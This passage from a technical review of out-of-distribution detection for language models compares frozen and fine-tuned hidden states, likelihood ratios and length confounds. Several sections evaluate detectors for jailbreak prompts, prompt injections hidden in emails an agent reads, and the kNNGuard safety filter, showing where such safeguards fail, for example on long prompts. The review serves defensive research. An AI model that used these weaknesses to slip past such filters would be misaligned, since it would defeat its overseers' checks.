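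The table gives FPR95 for Mahalanobis distance. The last column is a combined score that Chen and colleagues call GNOME.

| Reference set | OOD data | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 0.01% | 91.3% | 0.04% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 1.5% | 47.8% | 8.2% |
| Tweets | Wikipedia comments | 44.4% | 88.5% | 53.4% |
| Wikipedia comments | Tweets | 73.7% | 96.3% | 85.9% |
| News Category | Held-out classes | 90.1% | 58.2% | 64.8% |
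| AG News | Held-out classes | 87.6% | 64.1% | 63.3% |
| ROSTD | Held-out classes | 31.3% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| CLINC150 | Held-out classes | 73.3% | 12.3% | 14.9% |

Fine-tuning made detection worse on all four background shifts and better on all four sets of held-out classes. But frozen RoBERTa was close to perfect only on one pair of film-review datasets, IMDB and SST-2. When the reference set was Wikipedia comments and the OOD texts were tweets, it accepted nearly three quarters of the tweets as in-distribution. Text length alone could explain much of its success on the film reviews, since IMDB reviews average about 230 tokens and SST-2 sentences 19.

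Chen and colleagues think fine-tuning discards features that don't help with the classification task, such as length and word order, even though these can reveal where a text came from. While fine-tuning RoBERTa on SST-2, they repeatedly tested how well its vectors could be used to predict sentence length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Both accuracies fell during training, along with the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews.

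To test whether the loss of pretrained features causes the worse detection, the researchers also tried to preserve those features during fine-tuning. The most successful method trained the classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole model, so that the pretrained features changed less. This reduced the average FPR95 on background shifts from 81.0% to 60.3%, which supports the explanation. However, it raised FPR95 on held-out classes from 33.9% to 41.6%, and the frozen model still did far better on background shifts, at 29.9%.

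GNOME avoids choosing between the two models. It computes the Mahalanobis distance in each, standardises both distances using held-out ID texts, and takes the mean:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s_{\text{frozen}}(x)-\mu_{\text{frozen}}}{\sigma_{\text{frozen}}} + \frac{s_{\text{tuned}}(x)-\mu_{\text{tuned}}}{\sigma_{\text{tuned}}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each distance over those texts. Without this step, the model with longer vectors would dominate the sum. GNOME had an average FPR95 of 36.5% over the eight tests, compared with 50.3% for the frozen model and 57.4% for the fine-tuned one. GNOME runs two models on every input, which adds little computation with RoBERTa but a considerable amount for a service whose assistant has tens of billions of parameters.

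### New classes in the same domain

The case for frozen models is weakest on near-OOD text. Uppaal and colleagues split News Category, a dataset of news articles, into two groups of topics and used one as the reference set. Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.550 on the frozen model, hardly better than chance, and 0.877 after fine-tuning with the contrastive objective. The cluster explanation fits this result well, because articles on new topics fall into the same news cluster as those on familiar topics. Fine-tuning separates the familiar topics from one another and leaves the new ones outside them.

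However, the 0.550 understates how much information the frozen vectors contain. The nearest-neighbour score reached 0.816 on the same vectors, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.925. Mahalanobis distance describes every topic with one shared covariance matrix, which apparently hid differences that the nearest-neighbour score could still detect. The choice of vector also matters. In Chen and colleagues' tests with held-out classes, replacing the start token's vector with the mean over tokens lowered the frozen model's average FPR95 from 70.7% to 56.4%. Averaging the first and last layers lowered it further, to 47.5%. Fine-tuned RoBERTa had 33.9%, so a better vector closed more than half of the gap without any training.

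Liu and colleagues made a harder test from CLINC150. They took the 15 intents of its banking domain, used half as ID and treated the rest as OOD, then did the same for travel. These are the AUROCs:

| LLaMA model | Banking, Mahalanobis | Banking, cosine | Travel, Mahalanobis | Travel, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, frozen | 0.896 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.887 |
| 13B, frozen | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.942 | 0.922 |
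| 30B, frozen | 0.895 | 0.910 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| 65B, frozen | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.959 | 0.976 |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.980 | 0.978 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that near-OOD detection improves with scale. The largest frozen model, with 65 billion parameters, is clearly the best of the frozen ones, but Mahalanobis distance did worse with 30 billion parameters than with 13 billion in both domains. The fine-tuned 7B model did slightly better than the frozen 65B model, which is nine times its size. Even the frozen 65B model would make too many errors for most banks. With a threshold that accepts 95% of supported requests, it also accepted 25.5% of the unsupported banking requests under Mahalanobis distance and 20.0% under cosine distance.

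Some newer evidence suggests that scale helps. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) applied the label-free Mahalanobis distance to frozen Qwen3 models on CLINC150. AUROC rose from 0.856 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.903 at 4 billion, still well below the 0.984 that Podolskiy and colleagues obtained from a much smaller fine-tuned RoBERTa. Size doesn't always help, at least among older models. In Chen and colleagues' tests, frozen RoBERTa-large did worse than frozen RoBERTa-base on both background shifts and held-out classes.

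Later summaries tend to drop these distinctions. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports Liu and colleagues' first finding as being that large language models are effective OOD detectors without fine-tuning, but the finding was about far-OOD text. *Trust The Typical* describes a "fine-tuning paradox", in which training a model for a task damages the structure that detection needs. That describes RoBERTa on text from another domain or source, but for new classes in a familiar domain, fine-tuning improved detection in every comparison above.

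### Does the way of fine-tuning matter?

Fine-tuning didn't harm far-OOD detection in Liu and colleagues' main experiments. With all the training data, fine-tuning LLaMA-7B changed its Mahalanobis AUROC from 0.991 to 0.993 with SST-2 as the reference set, and from 0.997 to 0.995 with 20 Newsgroups. But fine-tuning made RoBERTa clearly worse in Uppaal and colleagues' experiments.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. Discriminative fine-tuning, the usual method for classification, replaces the model's output matrix with a small classifier that has one output per class. Their method, generative fine-tuning, keeps the output matrix and trains the model to write the class name after the input, such as "positive" after a favourable review. This is still next-token prediction, the task from pretraining, so it may rearrange the model's vectors less.

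With SST-2 as the reference set, discriminative fine-tuning overfitted more than generative fine-tuning, and every OOD score did worse with it, especially the distance-based scores. In plots of the generatively fine-tuned model's vectors, the 20 Newsgroups classes formed separate clusters, but the OOD texts stayed apart from all of them. This suggests that splitting a domain into class clusters harms detection only if OOD texts end up among those clusters.

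This comparison covers only one reference set, on which a frozen model already has an AUROC of 0.991. It can show that generative fine-tuning does no harm there, but the frozen score leaves almost no room for improvement. The contrast with RoBERTa is also hard to interpret, because LLaMA-7B is more than 50 times larger, reads text in one direction, and was fine-tuned by training small added matrices while its original weights stayed fixed. Any of these differences could have protected the pretrained structure. Nobody has yet varied them one at a time on the near-OOD tests, where fine-tuning has the most room to improve detection.

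Liu and colleagues also tested how few examples are enough. With one example per class, cosine distance had an AUROC of 0.991 for 20 Newsgroups, 0.954 for SST-2, 0.905 for the banking requests and 0.910 for the travel requests. Mahalanobis distance scored exactly 0.5 on all four, because each text is then its own class mean, which leaves no spread for estimating a covariance matrix. With ten examples per class, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.937 on the banking requests, compared with 0.968 for cosine distance.

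These results don't show that a frozen model needs only a few reference texts. The models were fine-tuned on the same few examples that served as the reference set, so the effects of fine-tuning and a small reference set can't be separated. In the SST-2 test with one example per class, the fine-tuned model classified sentences with 53.5% accuracy, barely better than chance, and cosine distance did worse than on the frozen model with a full reference set (0.954 against 0.990). Either the fine-tuning or the two-sentence reference set could be responsible for the lower score.

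### How narrow is the cone?

To support their explanation of why cosine distance works well on LLaMA models, Liu and colleagues measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between all pairs of $n$ texts:

$$A = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\left|\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} \frac{z_i^\top z_j}{\|z_i\|\,\|z_j\|}\right|$$

A value of 1 means that all vectors point in the same direction, while evenly spread vectors would give a value near 0. On CLINC150, RoBERTa-large had a value of 0.999 (an angle of roughly 2 degrees) and LLaMA-7B had 0.473 (roughly 62 degrees). LLaMA's vectors are much less crowded, but they are not spread evenly enough to be called isotropic. Vectors for requests within one domain were somewhat closer together, at 0.553 for banking and 0.531 for travel.

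Whether crowding harms detection is less certain. With SST-2 as the reference set, cosine distance had an AUROC of 0.919 on frozen RoBERTa-large and 0.990 on LLaMA-7B, which fits the explanation. Mahalanobis distance, which is less sensitive to crowding, had a higher AUROC on RoBERTa (0.971). But with 20 Newsgroups as the reference set, cosine distance reached 0.998 on both models, so crowding alone doesn't prevent an accurate ranking.

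Liu and colleagues also blame anisotropy, the crowding of embeddings into a narrow cone, for RoBERTa's mistakes on near-OOD requests. In one test, the supported intent was asking for a bank balance, and RoBERTa accepted most questions about bills, such as "what are my bills this month". LLaMA usually rejected these, but it also accepted "what is the balance on my bills". However, this RoBERTa had been fine-tuned, and Uppaal and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved RoBERTa's class means from a few degrees apart to about 90. Anisotropy is therefore a doubtful explanation for the errors that remain after fine-tuning. RoBERTa may have represented the meaning of such requests less precisely than LLaMA did.

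### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

A service that has already fine-tuned a model can also detect unfamiliar text without using hidden states at all. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare the probabilities that the original and the fine-tuned model assign to the same text:

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(x)}$$

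The ratio of the base model's likelihood to the fine-tuned model's has the same form as the theoretically best score, $p_{\text{OOD}}(x)/p_{\text{ID}}(x)$. The fine-tuned model estimates $p_{\text{ID}}(x)$, the likelihood of the text among familiar texts. The base model's likelihood stands in for $p_{\text{OOD}}(x)$, on the assumption that unfamiliar text will still be ordinary human language. Fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on the familiar texts, so the method needs no class labels.

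Suppose a long transfer request has a probability of $10^{-40}$ under the base model and $10^{-30}$ under the bank's fine-tuned model, while a short medical question has probabilities of $10^{-20}$ and $10^{-22}$. Judged by the fine-tuned model's probability alone, the medical question looks more familiar, because it has fewer tokens and so its probability is a product of fewer factors below 1. Dividing the base model's probability by the fine-tuned model's gives $10^{-10}$ for the transfer request and $10^{2}$ for the medical question, which correctly ranks the medical question as less familiar.

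With 20 Newsgroups as ID and the much shorter SST-2 sentences as OOD, the raw probability under a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had an AUROC of 0.008, which is an almost perfectly reversed ranking. The ratio had an AUROC of 1.000. Zhang and colleagues found near-perfect results for the ratio on all the far-OOD pairs they took from Uppaal and colleagues, but frozen RoBERTa had already solved these pairs, so these results give no reason to prefer the ratio.

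The near-OOD results are more informative. These are AUROCs for the same Llama 2 model and for Mahalanobis distance on a classifier fine-tuned with class labels, following Podolskiy and colleagues:

| Dataset | Probability under the fine-tuned model | Ratio | Mahalanobis, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.982 |

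The ratio is competitive on the first two datasets but clearly worse on CLINC150. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels help more there because CLINC150 has 150 classes, while the other two have at most about 12. The ratio's 0.917 is also not much better than the 0.903 Barkley and colleagues got from a frozen Qwen3 model without labels, although the models differ and the teams may have prepared the data differently. If the gap is really that small, fine-tuning a model just to compute this ratio would hardly be worthwhile.

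The assumption about ordinary language can also fail. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on legitimate messages and used the ratio to find spam. On the Enron emails, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.991, against 0.721 for the raw probability, but on text messages the raw probability did better, at 0.960 against 0.866. Spammers often misspell words to get past filters, and the base model assigns a low probability to such messages too. The numerator then falls along with the denominator, so the ratio is no longer unusually high.

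Short questions are harder still. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate maths problems from general yes/no questions using MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics. The ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.130. Using the ratio for the model's answer given the question raised the AUROC to 0.751, because MetaMath tends to respond to ordinary questions with pointless arithmetic. With a model fine-tuned on legal text, the same formula had an AUROC of only 0.131, while the ratio for the answer on its own reached 0.888. A service would therefore need some OOD examples to find out which version suits its model. It would also have to generate an answer before deciding whether to reject the question, losing the computational savings of detection from the input alone.

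## Do high scores reflect unfamiliar content or only text length?

Many of the near-perfect far-OOD results come from datasets that differ in length as well as topic. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2022) reports that 20 Newsgroups posts average 289 tokens, about 15 times as many as SST-2 sentences. A detector that separates these two datasets could be responding to topic, layout or only length.

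Length distorts an AUROC when it is related to both the detector's score and whether a text is ID or OOD. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem for scores meant to predict wrong answers. The error is systematic, so more test data doesn't help, and it can favour one method over another.

### A detector that only counts tokens

Suppose the bank tests a detector on 100 transfer requests and 100 medical questions, and every text has either 10 or 60 tokens:

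| | 10 tokens | 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer requests (ID) | 90 | 10 |
| Medical questions (OOD) | 10 | 90 |
| Texts per class after matching | 10 | 10 |

The detector scores each text by its number of tokens. A random medical question is longer than a random transfer request in 81% of pairs and equally long in 18%. The AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90, although the detector uses no information about medicine or banking.

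The bank can expose the detector's reliance on length by keeping equal numbers of ID and OOD texts at each length, which leaves 20 per class. A medical question is now longer in 25% of pairs and equally long in 50%, and the AUROC falls to 0.50. A detector that recognised medical vocabulary would keep its high AUROC. However, matching removes 160 of the 200 texts, and the result provides little evidence about lengths at which only one class was common.

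Real texts rarely have exactly equal lengths. In *How Language Models Process Out-of-Distribution Inputs*, Saghir (2026) therefore sorts the test texts into ten bins by token count, randomly drops texts until each bin has as many ID as OOD texts, and computes AUROC on the remaining texts. In the test with spam messages, this left only 59 of 200 texts per class.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) controls for length without discarding any texts. It fits a linear regression between length and the hidden states, then removes the direction the regression finds. This lowered the AUROC of a linear classifier for specious methodology in a source from 0.92 to 0.79, so length explained some but not all of the classifier's success. The hidden states may also encode length nonlinearly, which this method would not remove.

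The strictest control compares each text with a copy that lacks only the property of interest. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, applied this control to instructions that attackers hide in the emails and files an AI agent reads. A classifier using only seven numbers about text lengths and position in the conversation reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 in the usual test, but only 0.65 to 0.75 when each conversation was compared with the same conversation without the injection. Linear classifiers trained on hidden states also dropped, from a median of 0.99 to 0.87 in applications included in their training data. These classifiers had learned something about injections, but the usual test considerably overstated how much.

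### Scores based on attention

Some detectors use a model's attention weights, which state how much each token draws on the tokens before it. At position $t$ there are $t$ weights $a_1, \dots, a_t$ that add up to 1. Their entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its attention:

$$H_t = -\sum_{i=1}^{t} a_i \log a_i \le \log t$$

The maximum entropy grows with text length, from 2.3 at 10 tokens to 6.9 at 1,000. A long text can therefore have a higher entropy than any short text, whatever its content.

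Saghir tested this on Qwen3-0.6B with four tasks: toxic messages to a chatbot, jailbreak prompts (which try to get around a model's safety training), hate speech and spam. In each, the harmless texts were ID and the others OOD, so these are really tests of detecting unwanted content. Token count alone had an AUROC of 0.919 on spam and 0.874 on jailbreak prompts, which were about 3.2 times as long as the harmless prompts.

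Saghir examined attention entropy and two published scores: CED, which compares a text's embedding with and without other text attached, and RAUQ, which uses selected attention heads. The table gives the range of their correlations with length (ignoring sign) and their average AUROC after length matching.

| Score | Correlation with length | AUROC, length-matched |
|---|---|---|
| CED | 0.87–0.97 | 0.491 |
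| RAUQ | 0.62–0.91 | 0.511 |
| Attention entropy | 0.84–0.91 | 0.527 |

The confidence of WildGuard, a model trained to recognise harmful prompts, also had a correlation of at least 0.61 with length.

CED's near-chance result seems to understate how well the method works. Saghir later revised the paper under the title *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, using a version of CED that follows its released code more closely and measures Mahalanobis distances between embeddings. After length matching, this version averaged about 0.64 over the same four tasks and reached 0.828 on spam. The earlier result therefore depended on Saghir's implementation. The revision doesn't include RAUQ or attention entropy in its fixed-direction comparisons, so it gives no similar reason to doubt their results.

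### What a text is about and how the model processes it

A hidden state has $d$ numbers whether the text has 10 tokens or 1,000, so the possible distances between hidden states don't grow with text length. The actual distances can still depend on length. If token vectors were independent, the mean over $T$ of them would have a covariance $T$ times smaller than that of a single token. The means of 250-token texts would then have a fifth of the standard deviation of the means of 10-token texts, even if all the texts were about bank transfers. Real token vectors aren't independent, but each word still affects the mean more in a short text.

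Saghir proposes that hidden states offer two kinds of evidence. Embeddings show what a text is about, which should be enough to detect unfamiliar text that uses distinctive words, as spam does. The trajectory, meaning the changes from layer to layer, shows how the model processes the text. It should help when an unusual request uses ordinary words, as many jailbreak prompts do.

To measure the first kind, Saghir averaged the last layer's token vectors and took the mean cosine distance to the ten nearest reference texts. The trajectory score instead summarises each text in nine numbers and takes their Mahalanobis distance from the reference set. Several of the nine come from the similarity between a token's hidden states in neighbouring layers:

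$$c_\ell = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\cos\left(h_\ell^{(t)}, h_{\ell+1}^{(t)}\right)$$

Other scores measure how the spread of the token vectors changes across layers and how the attention and feed-forward terms compare. All nine scores had correlations with text length below 0.25.

The first version of the paper reported that neither score was better on every task. However, it had used labelled test data to decide, task by task, whether a high or a low trajectory score meant "unusual". The revision fixes the rule in advance, with larger distances always counting as more unusual. These are the length-matched AUROCs from both versions:

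| Task | Nearest neighbours, first version | Trajectory, first version | Nearest neighbours, revised | Trajectory, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic messages | 0.664 | 0.590 | 0.336 | 0.410 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 0.684 | 0.847 | 0.684 | 0.847 |
| Jailbreak prompts, resampled | 0.691 | 0.764 | 0.691 | 0.764 |
| Hate speech | 0.530 | 0.602 | 0.530 | 0.398 |
| Spam | 0.925 | 0.867 | 0.925 | 0.867 |
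| AG News, world news against sport | 0.924 | 0.751 | 0.924 | 0.751 |

Three of the revised values are 1 minus the earlier ones. A service with no labelled OOD examples couldn't have known to reverse the score, so the revised values are the ones that apply to an untrained detector. Under these values, both scores rank toxic messages as more familiar than harmless ones.

A distance can go wrong in this way even when OOD texts are centred farther from the reference mean. For any group of texts with mean $\nu$ and covariance $C$, the average squared Mahalanobis distance is

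$$\mathbb{E}[s] = (\nu-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\nu-\mu) + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}C).$$

The first term measures how far the group's centre has moved, and the second measures how widely its members are spread. In the trajectory features, the toxic messages' centre was farther away, which raised their average score by 0.52 relative to harmless messages, but the messages were more alike, which lowered it by 2.09. Saghir then stretched the spread of the toxic messages to match that of the harmless ones without moving their centre. On held-out messages, the AUROC rose from 0.457 to 0.572.

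The case for treating the trajectory as separate evidence isn't strong, and it rests mainly on the jailbreak prompts. Both jailbreak rows use one dataset, whose harmless and jailbreak prompts came from different collections. Length matching doesn't remove other differences between those collections. On held-out prompts from the same dataset, the trajectory's lead shrank (0.657 against 0.584), and matching left only 18 prompts per class, too few to tell which score is better.

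Saghir also compared layer 0, the token embeddings before any layer has processed them, with the last layer. On jailbreak prompts, matching lengths lowered the nearest-neighbour AUROC from 0.759 to 0.389 at layer 0, but only from 0.745 to 0.684 at the last layer. The score's correlation with length was 0.66 at layer 0 and 0.03 at the last layer. Saghir concludes that the layers construct a signal from embeddings that were near chance. The drop at layer 0 does show that the original 0.759 depended on length, but 0.389 is not very close to the chance level of 0.5. With lengths matched, jailbreak prompts tended to lie closer to the harmless reference prompts than other harmless prompts did, so the embeddings may well differ between the classes even though this score ranks them in the wrong order.

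### Long prompts and short reference texts

Length can also make a useful detector look bad. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, examined kNNGuard, a filter that needs no training but needs 50 allowed and 50 disallowed examples. At each of nine layers, it finds the 13 examples whose last-token hidden states are closest to the new prompt's and uses their labels as votes on whether to reject it. A second branch does the same with vectors from a separate sentence-embedding model. The November 2026 audit covered harmful content and answers that a source passage doesn't support. Neither task is OOD detection, but the filter relies on nearest-neighbour distances, which are also used for OOD detection.

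With examples of at most 256 tokens, the hidden-state branch had an AUROC of 0.742 for harmful content and 0.994 for unsupported answers on prompts that were equally short. On prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, it fell to 0.554 and 0.556. Ronchetti tried two remedies. A mixed reference set has 25 short and 25 long examples per class. The alternative keeps separate short and long sets of 50 per class and chooses between them by the prompt's length. All figures are averages over Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, for the hidden-state branch alone:

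| Reference examples | Harmful content, 257–1,000 tokens | Harmful content, over 1,000 | Unsupported answers, 257–1,000 tokens | Unsupported answers, over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short only | 0.682 | 0.554 | 0.710 | 0.556 |
| Mixed lengths | 0.716 | 0.672 | 0.853 | 0.570 |
| Separate sets | 0.782 | 0.722 | 0.649 | 0.607 |

Mixing lengths helped in all four cases, though barely for unsupported answers in the longest prompts. But on short harmful-content prompts, it lowered the AUROC of the two branches combined from 0.810 to 0.791 with Qwen and from 0.746 to 0.700 with Gemma. Ronchetti attributes this drop to standardising two different clusters of vectors with one mean and one standard deviation.

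Separate sets avoid that loss, and Ronchetti recommends them as the default. But they made detection of unsupported answers worse on medium-length prompts. In that test, the long set contained only examples of more than 512 tokens, while the filter used it for everything above 256 tokens. A service would do better to draw its long set from the full range of lengths it uses that set for.

Part of the problem remains even with long examples, because one last-token vector has to represent thousands of tokens. Ronchetti also read the hidden state at every 256th token and averaged the two highest scores. This raised the AUROC from 0.722 to 0.828 for harmful content in long prompts. It didn't help with unsupported answers, because the answer came at the end of the prompt and the earlier hidden states were computed without it.

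The hidden states themselves differed greatly between short and longer prompts. In Qwen, the mean vector of the short allowed examples had a cosine similarity of 0.840 with the mean of new short allowed prompts, but only 0.179 with that of medium ones and 0.255 with that of long ones. These figures come from the benchmark for unsupported answers, which combines six datasets. All the short examples came from one of those datasets, so some of the apparent effect of length may be due to the source. The harmful-content results are better evidence that length matters because they come from a single dataset.

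This would probably cause false alarms for the bank's assistant. If its reference set contains only one-line transfer requests, a message that explains the transfer in three paragraphs may look unfamiliar.

### Which near-perfect results are in doubt?

Text length is most likely to confound the results for pairs that include SST-2. Zhang and colleagues' raw probabilities ranked 20 Newsgroups and SST-2 almost perfectly backwards, which suggests how well length alone can separate the two datasets. Reversing that score would give an AUROC of 0.992, about the same as the distance scores of frozen LLaMA models with SST-2 as the reference set. Length can also affect Zhang and colleagues' likelihood ratio, because its logarithm is a sum over tokens too.

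Chen, Bi and colleagues provide further evidence. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2 and compared four ways of reducing a text to one vector, using Mahalanobis distance to detect 20 Newsgroups. They also measured how accurately a classifier could predict sentence length from each vector:

| Vector | Accuracy of predicting length | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Start token, last layer | 48.6% | 0.905 |
| Mean over tokens, last layer | 61.7% | 0.932 |
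| Start token, all layers averaged | 67.7% | 0.943 |
| Mean over tokens, all layers averaged | 91.3% | 0.9999 |

The two columns rise together. The last vector was also the best for predicting grammar and word content, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length. But the same change of vector raised the AUROC from 0.699 to 0.976 for IMDB reviews, which are much longer than SST-2 sentences, and only from 0.976 to 0.979 for unsupported CLINC150 requests.

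This also affects the case against fine-tuning, because frozen RoBERTa's clearest advantage was on IMDB and SST-2. If fine-tuning hurt detection there by making text length harder to infer from the vectors, a service could make up much of the loss by counting tokens.

Length is a less convincing explanation for other far-OOD results. Uppaal and colleagues' frozen model rarely misclassified IMDB reviews as newsgroup posts, although the two have fairly close average lengths (230 tokens for reviews and 289 for posts). The detector must have used something other than length, which could be the layout of newsgroup posts as easily as their subject. Length could more easily explain the result for RTE, whose texts average 48 tokens.

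The nearest-neighbour score, which uses distances between hidden states, still reached an AUROC of 0.924 on AG News after length matching, so Saghir's results for attention scores don't show that such distances fail on changes of topic. The revised paper adds tests on four datasets of requests, matched by word count. The nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.921 on ROSTD, 0.806 on SNIPS, 0.668 on CLINC150 and 0.573 on Banking77, and beat the trajectory score on all four.

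Length is less likely to inflate scores on near-OOD tests that split one dataset by class, because both halves come from the same collection and usually have similar lengths. Even so, Saghir's length-matched score of 0.668 on CLINC150 is far below the 0.856 that Barkley and colleagues obtained from a frozen Qwen3 model of the same size. Saghir also used a different distance and at most 500 reference requests, so length matching may account for little of that gap. Running Barkley and colleagues' method on a length-matched sample of CLINC150 would show how much of the gap comes from length matching.

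## What does an untrained linear projection lose?

Many detectors shrink hidden states before scoring them. A covariance matrix has 8,256 distinct entries for 128 dimensions and 8.4 million for 4,096, so a service can estimate the smaller one from far fewer reference texts. The easiest way to shrink a vector is to multiply it by a matrix that nobody trained for the task, such as a random matrix or the principal directions of the reference set. This projection can lose information, and its fixed weights can't learn from new examples. How much either problem matters depends on the matrix, how much the new text differs from the reference texts, and what the detector does with the result.

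### Invertible maps and null spaces

Some linear maps lose nothing. If $A$ is a square, invertible matrix, then $z$ can always be recovered from $Az$. The mean becomes $A\mu$ and the covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$, so the Mahalanobis distance stays the same:

$$(Az-A\mu)^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}(Az-A\mu) = (z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

Such a map can change Euclidean and cosine distance. It can also change Mahalanobis distance with shrinkage, because shrinkage adds the same variance to every direction in whichever coordinates are used.

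Whitening is an invertible map that multiplies $z-\mu$ by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. Familiar vectors then have uncorrelated coordinates and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The Euclidean length of a whitened vector is the Mahalanobis distance of the original from $\mu$.

A matrix $P$ that maps $d$ dimensions to a smaller number $k$ can't be inverted. Its null space, the set of vectors that it maps to zero, has at least $d-k$ dimensions. If an unfamiliar text differs from a familiar one by a shift $\delta$ in the null space, then

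$$P(z+\delta) = Pz + P\delta = Pz,$$

and the two texts have identical projections. No later score can separate them, however much data its makers train it on. Going from 4,096 dimensions to 128 leaves a null space of at least 3,968 dimensions.

Most shifts lie only partly in the null space, so a projection weakens them without erasing them. In the earlier two-dimensional example, transfer requests had standard deviations of 4 and 0.5. The slangy transfer was at (6, 0) and the unsupported card request at (1, 2). The table shows how unusual each request looks after projection to one dimension, measured in standard deviations of the projected familiar requests.

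| Dimension kept | Slangy transfer (ID) | Freeze my card (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Diagonal, (1, 1)/√2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Second coordinate | 0 | 4.0 |

Only the second coordinate gives the right order, but a detector using it alone would miss the earlier unsupported request at (7, 0). *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point more generally, that a few dimensions can separate familiar text very well from one kind of unfamiliar text while dropping what a detector needs for other kinds. In their theory, the best features change with the assumed distribution of out-of-distribution inputs.

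### What the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees

The usual defence of random projection is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. *ABLE* (2026), a method for comparing language models, relies on it to shrink vectors of about 100,000 numbers. It draws the entries of a $k \times d$ matrix $R$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/k$. For $M$ points fixed in advance, the lemma states that with high probability every pair satisfies

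$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\|z_i-z_j\| \;\le\; \|Rz_i-Rz_j\| \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)\,\|z_i-z_j\|,$$

provided that $k$ is at least a constant times $\log M/\varepsilon^2$. The original number of dimensions doesn't appear in this condition.

But the constant in the bound matters. In a common version, keeping all squared distances among 1,000 texts within 10% of their original values takes about 5,900 dimensions, more than a 4,096-dimensional hidden state has. Instead of using the bound, *ABLE* chose $k$ by how well the shortened vectors worked on later tasks.

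The lemma is also about Euclidean distance, and a shift of several standard deviations along a low-variance direction can be a small Euclidean distance. The card request lies about 2.2 from the mean, less than the ordinary spread of transfer requests in the first coordinate. A random projection can preserve that distance accurately and still make the request hard to detect, because it mixes the first coordinate's large variation into every new coordinate. In the diagonal row of the table, this mixing reduced a deviation of 4 standard deviations to 0.7. Computing a Mahalanobis distance after the projection can't undo the mixing if the projection has reduced the number of dimensions.

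Random projection is safer for measuring the overall arrangement of many vectors. *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* (2026) reduces hidden states to 64 dimensions before computing statistics that rank a model's layers. The ranking stayed stable with larger projections and in the full hidden space. Those statistics describe whole sets of hidden states, but a detector has to judge one text at a time.

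### Principal components keep variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the $k$ directions in which the reference set varies most. No other projection to $k$ dimensions reconstructs the reference vectors with a smaller average squared error. In the bank example, PCA keeps the first coordinate and discards the one that reveals the card request.

Two image studies found that this can happen in practice. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) examined a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The low-variance components contributed little to classification, but OOD pictures varied more along them than familiar pictures did. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) looked for defects in photographs of industrial products and found that the components that varied little among normal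 products were the ones that separated out the defective products. In text, OOD requests also stood out in the low-variance directions of Podolskiy and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa.

Other evidence, however, favors keeping the high-variance directions. In Balachandran's summaries of attention heads, the top 10% of directions by variance held most of the difference between ID and OOD inputs. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that removing the low-variance part of image features often improved detection. For convolutional networks, using one set of components for all classes improved most scores. For fine-tuned vision transformers, a separate set for each predicted class worked better.

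These findings are compatible because no one can tell from familiar data alone where OOD data will lie. A service can measure exactly how much variance its projection keeps, but that percentage is not an estimate of how much OOD signal survives.

### An idealised example with 4,096 dimensions

A simplified calculation shows how large these effects can be. Suppose the hidden states of familiar texts are whitened and Gaussian, with 4,096 dimensions and a mean of zero. Those of unfamiliar texts have the same spread, but their mean is shifted by a vector $\delta$ of length 5. Real hidden states won't satisfy these assumptions exactly, so the results illustrate the mechanism but don't predict performance on any benchmark.

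A score that reads the hidden state along one direction $u$ of length 1 is $u^\top z$. Familiar scores have a mean of 0 and unfamiliar ones a mean of $u^\top\delta$, both with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between a random unfamiliar score and a random familiar one therefore has a variance of 2, and the AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u^\top\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

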